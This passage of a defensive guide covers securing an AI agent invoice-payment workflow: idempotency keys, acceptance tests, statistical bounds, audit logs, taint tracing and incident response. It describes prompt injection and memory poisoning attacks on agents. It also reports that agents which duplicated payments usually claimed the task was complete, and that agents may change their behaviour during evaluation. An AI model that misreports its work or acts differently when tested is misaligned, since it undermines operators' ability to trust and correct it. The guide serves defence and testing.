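Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for tasks such as billing, e-mail and software releases. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests went through.

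Until a delayed payment takes effect, it looks exactly like one that never happened, so an agent that always retries missing payments will also retry delayed ones. No amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows how long a request can remain in progress. Waiting works if that limit is known and short. In Li's tests, a two-minute wait was enough in 99% of runs when every delayed request took 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

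The better solution is to attach an idempotency key, which ScopeGate can also require, so that the receiving service carries out the request at most once. Letting agents attach keys to every action cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all occurred when an agent had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, so ordinary code should create the key and the planner should be unable to change it.

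*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates a key from the agent's identity, the kind of action, its contents and the current time period. The time period is a poor choice for invoices, because a retry in the next period would get a new key. The payment service could instead use

*key = hash(supplier, invoice number, instalment number)*

where *hash* turns these details into a short fingerprint. The key then stays the same whether the service retries after a minute or a week, and an employee who pays through the service gets the same key as the workflow. The amount is left out on purpose. In Li's simulated billing service, as at Stripe, a request that repeats a key with different details fails, so a changed amount would cause an error and not a second payment.

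A key doesn't stop a supplier from sending the same bill under two invoice numbers. The service's rule against paying more than the company still owes on the order covers that case.

The company shouldn't rely on its own log of completed payments to prevent duplicates. APPA's log, for example, includes only actions that a tool has reported as successful. If the bank pays but its reply gets lost, the payment won't be in the log, and a rule against paying twice would allow a second payment. For this reason, Kravchenko and colleagues recommend using idempotency keys or checking the real outcome.

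Developers should also look for automatic retries in the software that connects the workflow to the bank. In Li's tests, a common kind of automatic retry reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it repeated requests before any error reached the model. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a person or ordinary code has to compare the bank statement with the invoices.

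If the bank doesn't accept keys, the payment service should mark the payment as "outcome unknown" and block any repeat, including a manual one. It can release the block when the bank confirms that the payment failed, or when the bank's stated processing time has passed and an up-to-date statement shows no payment. If the bank doesn't state a processing time, an employee has to ask the bank what happened. Li found that agents duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check the result (13%) than when they could look it up (28% to 31%). This was because agents without a lookup usually asked a person who could find out.

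## Test the whole process and watch it in use

The payment service, the hold queue and the approval screen can each pass their own tests and still fail when used together. For example, the payment service may correctly refuse an unconfirmed account, but a fault in the queue may prevent employees from ever seeing the held invoice. The company should therefore test the whole process, from the arrival of an e-mail to the entry on the bank statement, before the workflow pays a real supplier.

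### Five results to measure together

An acceptance test decides whether a company puts a system into use. For the invoice workflow, it should measure five results on the same version of the system:

- **Attacker goals reached**, such as a payment to the wrong account, a false entry in a supplier record or a confidential price in a reply.
- **Correct work completed**, meaning honest invoices paid in full, once, to the right account.
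- **Correct work withheld**, meaning honest invoices that the workflow held or refused.
- **Human time**, including phone calls, approvals and false alarms.
- **Delay**, from the arrival of an invoice to its payment, both for a typical invoice and for the slowest 5%.

A defence that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first measure, and only the other four show its drawbacks. Withheld work needs a separate count because a late payment and a wrong payment cost the company very different amounts.

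Wu and colleagues, who traced planted documents through to the actions they caused, used two ratios that keep these apart. If a test has *N* trials, the software acts in *E* of them and *U* of those actions are wrong, then

*coverage = E / N* and *selective risk = U / E*

In the test with the planted pair of documents, the source-exclusion gate cut coverage from 100% to 82% and selective risk from 1.7% to zero. A gate that refuses everything has zero coverage and undefined selective risk. Trials in which the model returned no usable answer still count towards *N*, so a system can't improve its coverage by crashing on hard cases.

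In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a stricter score. They pair each legitimate task with a harmful version, and count a success only if the system completes the first and blocks the second. Averaged over four test suites, their defence completed 90.6% of legitimate tasks and stopped 87.3% of attacks, but succeeded on only 79.0% of pairs. The undefended system completed about 95% of legitimate tasks and succeeded on 29% of pairs.

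Paired tests work particularly well for notices of new bank details. Testers can write an honest notice and a fraudulent one with identical wording, so that only the supplier's answer on the phone differs. This tests whether the phone call works, and the pair counts as a success if the company pays the new account after the honest notice but not after the fraudulent one.

### Check what changed in the records

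After each run, ordinary code should compare the supplier record, the payment list and the outgoing messages with what they ought to contain. The agent's report is a poor substitute because, in Li's tests, agents that had duplicated an action usually reported that they had completed the task.

A model is also a poor grader, because the same injection might fool both it and the agent, and because models differ in how much they let through. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) gave models a list of suspicious information flows and asked which ones to block. Of the 187 flows the test's designers had labelled genuine, the weakest model let through about 61 and the strongest about 8. A company's measured attack success rate could therefore change when it switches graders, even if the workflow stays the same.

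Wu and colleagues checked their scoring by having a second program recalculate all 1,980 results from the saved files. Scoring code can also make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer because of its wording, so an employee should read samples of both the runs it marked as passes and the runs it marked as failures.

Tests should look like ordinary work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Testers can use realistic supplier names and amounts, connect the workflow to a copy of the accounting system and a test bank account, and mix the attacks with normal invoices.

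### Make sure the attacks could have worked

AgentDojo's standard attacks are no longer very useful for testing defences for current models because, as Kravchenko and colleagues note, leading models already resist them without help. If the undefended agent and three defended ones all have an attack success rate of 0%, the test can't rank them, and a vendor could truthfully report a perfect result for a defence that does nothing.

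AgentDojo is still useful for measuring how much legitimate work a defence prevents. New attacks can also make its tasks informative again, as Wang and colleagues found when they added cases of parameter poisoning.

AgentThreatBench, one of the two suites that Kravchenko and colleagues used instead, has 24 tasks based on a published list of the main security risks for agents. It adds attacks through memory, where false text enters in one step and does harm in a later one. It scores each run by checking what the agent stored and delivered. When the instructions encouraged the agent to follow text in documents, attacks on the unprotected versions succeeded 40.0% to 69.2% of the time, so APPA had real attacks to stop.

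Those figures, however, are for an agent deliberately given careless instructions. Under ordinary instructions, attacks on the same study's two FIDES set-ups succeeded in at most 3.3% of runs, compared with up to 30.8% under the careless ones. If a company uses a current model, most hijacking attacks will probably also fail before they reach its other defences.

Testers can avoid this problem by leaving the model out and sending the payment service the calls that a fully hijacked planner would make, with every kind of wrong account, amount and supplier. The service should refuse them all, and the result will still hold if the company later switches to a weaker model. Testers should then run complete attacks, with the defences on and off, because a test that starts at the payment service can't find a route that bypasses it.

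### What zero successful attacks can prove

Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. A simple calculation gives the highest true success rate that would fit such a result. If every run has the same independent probability *p* of a successful attack, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

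*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 1,320 runs, the bound is about 0.23%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same bound and is easier to remember.

But the runs were not independent. They reused 44 task designs, 24 from AgentThreatBench and 20 from the researchers' own suite. Each design ran 30 times with different models, instructions and random seeds. If each design counts once, *n* is 44 and the bound rises to about 6.6%. If the designs were a random sample of office tasks, up to about one task in 15 could have a weakness that the test missed.

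How much the repetitions add depends on how similar the results are within a design. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if all 30 always end the same way. With *m* runs per design, the effective number of runs is roughly

*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

| Correlation within a design | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,320 | 0.23% |
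| 0.1 | 338 | 0.88% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 44 | 6.6% |

*ρ* can't be estimated from a test with no successful attacks, so a cautious company should use the last row. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues based their statistics on 20 tasks rather than the 60 trials they ran with them.

A company can also use the calculation to work out how large its own test has to be. If no attack succeeds, the company needs 299 independent cases to show at the 95% level that the success rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Writing 299 different attacks is much more work than running 10 attacks 30 times, but it gives much better evidence.

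Both bounds cover only attacks like the ones in the test, but a real attacker can study the workflow's responses and try something new. Dai and colleagues found that the average attack success rate against their own defence rose from 12.7% on the standard tests to between 20.9% and 24.5% when the attacks disguised the evidence the defence relies on.

So the company also needs testers who know the design and can change their attacks as they go. They report each weakness they found and how long it took to find, rather than a percentage. For a rule in ordinary code, such as the one for account numbers, reading the code and testing every condition gives better assurance than testing with thousands more e-mails.

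### Keep one record of each task

After launch, the company needs to be able to reconstruct why the workflow took a particular action. The joint guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under the agent's own trusted identity, so a list of payments and the account used for each would not reveal the attack.

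The log has to connect each action to what the planner had read. If the e-mail system, the agent and the bank keep separate logs, somebody has to match the entries by time, which is slow and error-prone when the workflow handles many invoices at once. Ordinary code should instead assign each task a number, and every log entry for that task should include it.

| Part of the record | What it holds for the changed bank details |
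|---|---|
| Task | The employee's request and the versions of the model, instructions and policy |
| Sources | Each document, field and note that entered a model's input, with its version and author |
| Labels | The trust and reader labels at each step, and any endorsement |
| Calls | Each requested call, the source of each argument, and the rule that allowed or refused it |
| Approvals | What the screen showed, who decided, when, and the result of the phone call |
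| Effects | The supplier record before and after, and the bank's confirmation |

Refused calls are as important to monitor as successful ones. Ten refused payments to the same unknown account, for example, are a strong sign of an attack.

The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to their logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. They concede that full logs are large and repetitive, but the company can save space by storing each document once and recording only its hash in later entries. Because the log contains suppliers' text, it is an untrusted source for any agent that reads it, as the attack on Grafana's assistant showed. It also contains private prices, so it needs the same access limits as the files copied into it.

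### Trace influence after the text has changed

Searching the log for an attacker's words will miss many effects. A model may paraphrase a supplier's sentence, let it affect a decision without repeating it, or save it in a note that another run uses days later. NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues introduced in April 2026, looks for all three after a run finishes.

It first builds a graph of the run that connects each outside source to the steps that followed. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the note's origin with it, so that the connection survives into later sessions. For each consequential action, it then looks for traces of the source:

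1. It checks whether a unique marker, which it added to the source when the agent read it, appears in the action.
2. It looks for shared wording.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts using their vectors, first for the whole source and then piece by piece, so that one sentence in a long page isn't lost.
4. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained neutral text.

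Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios across 20 frameworks for building agents. In half of the scenarios, outside text was meant to influence a consequential action.

| System | Real influence found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 |

NeuroTaint's flags were correct 92.1% of the time (precision), and it caught 93.5% of the cases it should have flagged (recall). Most of the 13 cases it missed involved repeated rewording. The check took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. It runs after the agent has acted, so it doesn't slow the agent, but it also can't stop a payment.

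The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence than it looks. FIDES is designed to be cautious so that it prevents harmful actions, and this test counts that caution as false alarms. The FIDES set-up also flagged nothing in four of the 20 sets of software. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, which suggests a problem with how FIDES was connected.

The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves and ran them on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. The researchers attribute such drops to stronger models stopping some attacks before any action, in cases that were still labeled as needing a flag. A company should label its test cases by what happened in each run.

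In the invoice workflow, outside text influences almost every payment, because the company pays in response to suppliers' invoices, so an alarm for each influence would be useless. Tracing is more useful in an investigation, when the company already suspects one document and wants to know what it affected. Labels give too long a list, because they include every action taken after the planner read the document. NeuroTaint gives a shorter list, but it may miss about one case in 15. Investigators can start with the shorter list, but should work through the longer one before they declare the incident over.

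### Check the workflow before an irreversible step

SafeFlow, from July 2026, uses similar tracing while the agents are working. It is meant for groups of agents, where each step may look harmless by itself. For instance, one agent might read a password file, another might rewrite the contents, and a third might send the result to an outside address.

A model in SafeFlow first labels the risks in the request, such as access to credentials. SafeFlow copies these labels to every message and handover, and holds back irreversible actions. It then reconstructs the whole path and applies fixed rules. An action that would send protected data outside goes ahead only if the task requires it and the recipient is authorised.

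Across the four suites, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the best of three other defences cut it to 27.5%. Many of these attacks were harmful requests from the user, which are a minor concern for an accounts department. On the suite that focuses on prompt injection, the rate fell from 71.8% to 11.8%.

SafeFlow added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. That delay hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but false alarms would matter more. SafeFlow's average false positive rate was 5.9%, compared with 1.4% for the undefended system. At 5.9%, a company with 2,000 invoices a day would have about 118 interruptions a day.

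People designing a log can learn from SafeFlow's failures. It missed attacks when the record lacked a link between two steps or when the model overlooked a risk in the request. It also held legitimate actions when information about who had authorised them was missing. When the researchers let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%.

An attack success rate above 10% is too high for payments. Exact rules are hard to specify for messages that several agents have helped to write, so SafeFlow could add a check on those messages. The account number should still come from the verified record.

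### Respond to a suspected compromise

Suppose the company discovers that a supplier's e-mail from ten days ago was forged, and that the workflow saved a note based on it. The joint guidance tells companies to prepare and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from such an event. For the invoice workflow, these steps would work in roughly this order:

1. **Stop actions.** Switch off payments, replies and record changes at the services that carry them out. An instruction to the agent to stop isn't enough, because the agent may be following somebody else's instructions. Cancel scheduled payments that the bank hasn't sent yet, and ask the bank to recall any suspicious ones that it has.
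2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel the workflow's tokens, including those that its tools and any other agents hold. Issue new ones only when the investigation is finished.
3. **Save the evidence and remove the source.** Copy the logs, the e-mail and the memory store to a place the workflow can't reach. Then take the e-mail, its attachments and every indexed passage from them out of the searchable store.
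4. **Clean the memory.** Delete every note and summary based on the e-mail, including notes based on other notes. If the records of origin are incomplete, restore the memory from a copy made before the e-mail arrived.
5. **Review the affected decisions.** List every action taken after the false text entered the planner's input, including those that employees approved. Check payments first, then supplier records, then messages.

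The order of the third step matters because deleting the e-mail first could destroy the only evidence of what it changed. The first step should also be possible without a meeting. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, a payment service can restrict them after three refused calls to unknown accounts.

Good records shorten the review. At 2,000 invoices a day, the workflow has handled 20,000 since the forged e-mail arrived. If the log shows that 40 of those runs read the e-mail or the note, and each takes 15 minutes to check, the review takes 10 hours. Without that information, all 20,000 would need checking, which would take 5,000 hours.

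Before the workflow restarts, the company should add the attack and several variations of it to its acceptance test and run the test again. It may also have to notify the suppliers whose prices leaked.

### What official guidance asks of companies

The joint guidance comes from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and dates from May 2026. Its advice to organisations that deploy agents includes these points:

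- Start with low-risk tasks and extend the agent's access in stages, going back a stage after failures.
- Never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and use short-lived credentials for powerful actions.
- Let designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, not the agent.
- Make the system stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.
- Log tool calls, memory use, decisions and changes to privileges.
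- Keep versions that allow a return to a known good state.

The agencies also state that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this excludes an agent that decides which account to pay. A workflow fits the advice better if the planner reads and matches invoices while a payment service in ordinary code decides whether to pay. Even then, the company would have to judge whether contracts and supplier prices count as sensitive.

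The agencies give broad advice but don't say which measures work best. They list prompt-injection filters, a second agent that checks the first, and strict limits on privileges, with no figures for any of them. They attribute this to existing evaluation methods, which can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

OWASP, an open community of security specialists, drew on thousands of real incidents and expert opinion for its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, where a system can do more than it should. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises companies to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be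 fooled, and to put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

OWASP has a separate list for agents. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's summary, describes the list's principle of "least agency", which is to give an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's advice to controls that act while an agent runs.

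The US standards agency, NIST, has published less that a company could apply to agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI, and the project took this name in October 2026.) The project's proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents, but so far only the overlay for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) has even a draft outline. Until the agent overlays appear, a company can use the general catalogue for access, logging and incident response, but it has to work out for itself how the controls apply to a planner that reads outsiders' text.

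### The evidence missing from fraud detection

Fraud detection resembles invoice work because both involve judging claims from people who may be lying. Gabani's July 2026 review examined 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related security work. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation gave a clear figure for the time or money each decision took. One reported how long a batch of cases took, another counted tokens, and three included evidence from reviewers or users. Most reported accuracy on stored data or case studies.

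One of the most detailed examples is a system that investigates credit-card fraud. Its developers tested it on 500 investigations and checked whether its evidence was relevant and its reasoning consistent. They did not report its speed, its cost per decision, the accuracy of its probabilities or how it performed under attack. An accounts department could learn from the study that the approach is promising, but not whether the department could afford to run such a system.

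Gabani proposes a minimum of five questions for anyone who wants to put such a system into use:

1. How fast must the process be, and what share of cases will go to the model?
2. What does each decision cost at the expected volume, and is the benefit worth it?
3. Which outputs trigger an action, which go to a person and which do nothing?
4. Does the evidence support the model's explanations, and can tests detect invented ones?
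5. What happens under prompt injection and when someone plants false documents?

Gabani considers a system without most of these answers to be still a prototype. Effects on people, such as reviewers' workload and their tendency to trust the model too much, need to be measured separately.

The gap may partly reflect what gets published, because companies have good reason not to tell fraudsters how their systems work. Gabani also coded the sources alone, and searched specifically for moderation systems in use but not for fraud systems. Without published evidence, a company has to ask vendors for these figures or measure them itself.

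### An acceptance sheet for the invoice workflow

The thresholds below are examples for a company that receives 2,000 invoices a day. The right thresholds depend on what a mistake and an hour of staff time cost. If the workflow wrongly holds 5% of invoices and each hold takes five minutes to resolve, staff spend more than eight hours a day on them, or about one full-time job.

| Test | Cases | Pass if |
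|---|---|---|
| Attacks through every untrusted source on the map | 300 different designs | No payment to an unverified account, no false entry in a verified field and no private price in a message |
| A hijacked planner's calls, sent straight to the payment service | Every argument and every condition in the payment rule | The service refuses them all |
| Testers who know the design and adapt their attacks | Ten working days | They reach none of the same goals |
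| Ordinary past invoices | 1,000 | At least 950 paid correctly, none paid wrongly, and the rest on hold with a stated reason |
| Honest invoices that arrive during an attack | 300 | At least 270 paid correctly and none paid wrongly |
| Honest and fraudulent notices of new bank details | 50 pairs | Both halves right in every pair, with honest changes confirmed within three working days |
| Approval requests with a planted error | 50, spread over normal work | Employees reject at least 45 |
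| Timeouts and outages | 20 of each kind | No duplicate payment and no lost invoice |
| Staff time | Four weeks of supervised use | No more than one full-time job |
| Delay | The same four weeks | At least 95% of undisputed invoices paid by their due date |
| Log | 20 payments chosen at random | A reviewer can identify every source and approval within ten minutes |
| Incident drill | One false note planted in memory | Payments stop within five minutes, and the list of affected decisions is complete by the end of the day |

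If none of the 300 attack designs succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% for attacks of the same kinds. A single success should fail the row, because the payment rule is meant to prevent any payment to an unverified account, so one such payment means the code or the map has a fault.

During the four supervised weeks, an employee releases each payment, so a fault causes a delay rather than a financial loss. The company can then let the workflow pay small invoices by itself and raise the limit in steps. The company should repeat the attack and invoice tests whenever it changes the model, a tool, a prompt or a rule, since any of these changes can make earlier results invalid. If only the payment tests fail, the workflow can still match invoices and prepare payments for an employee to make.
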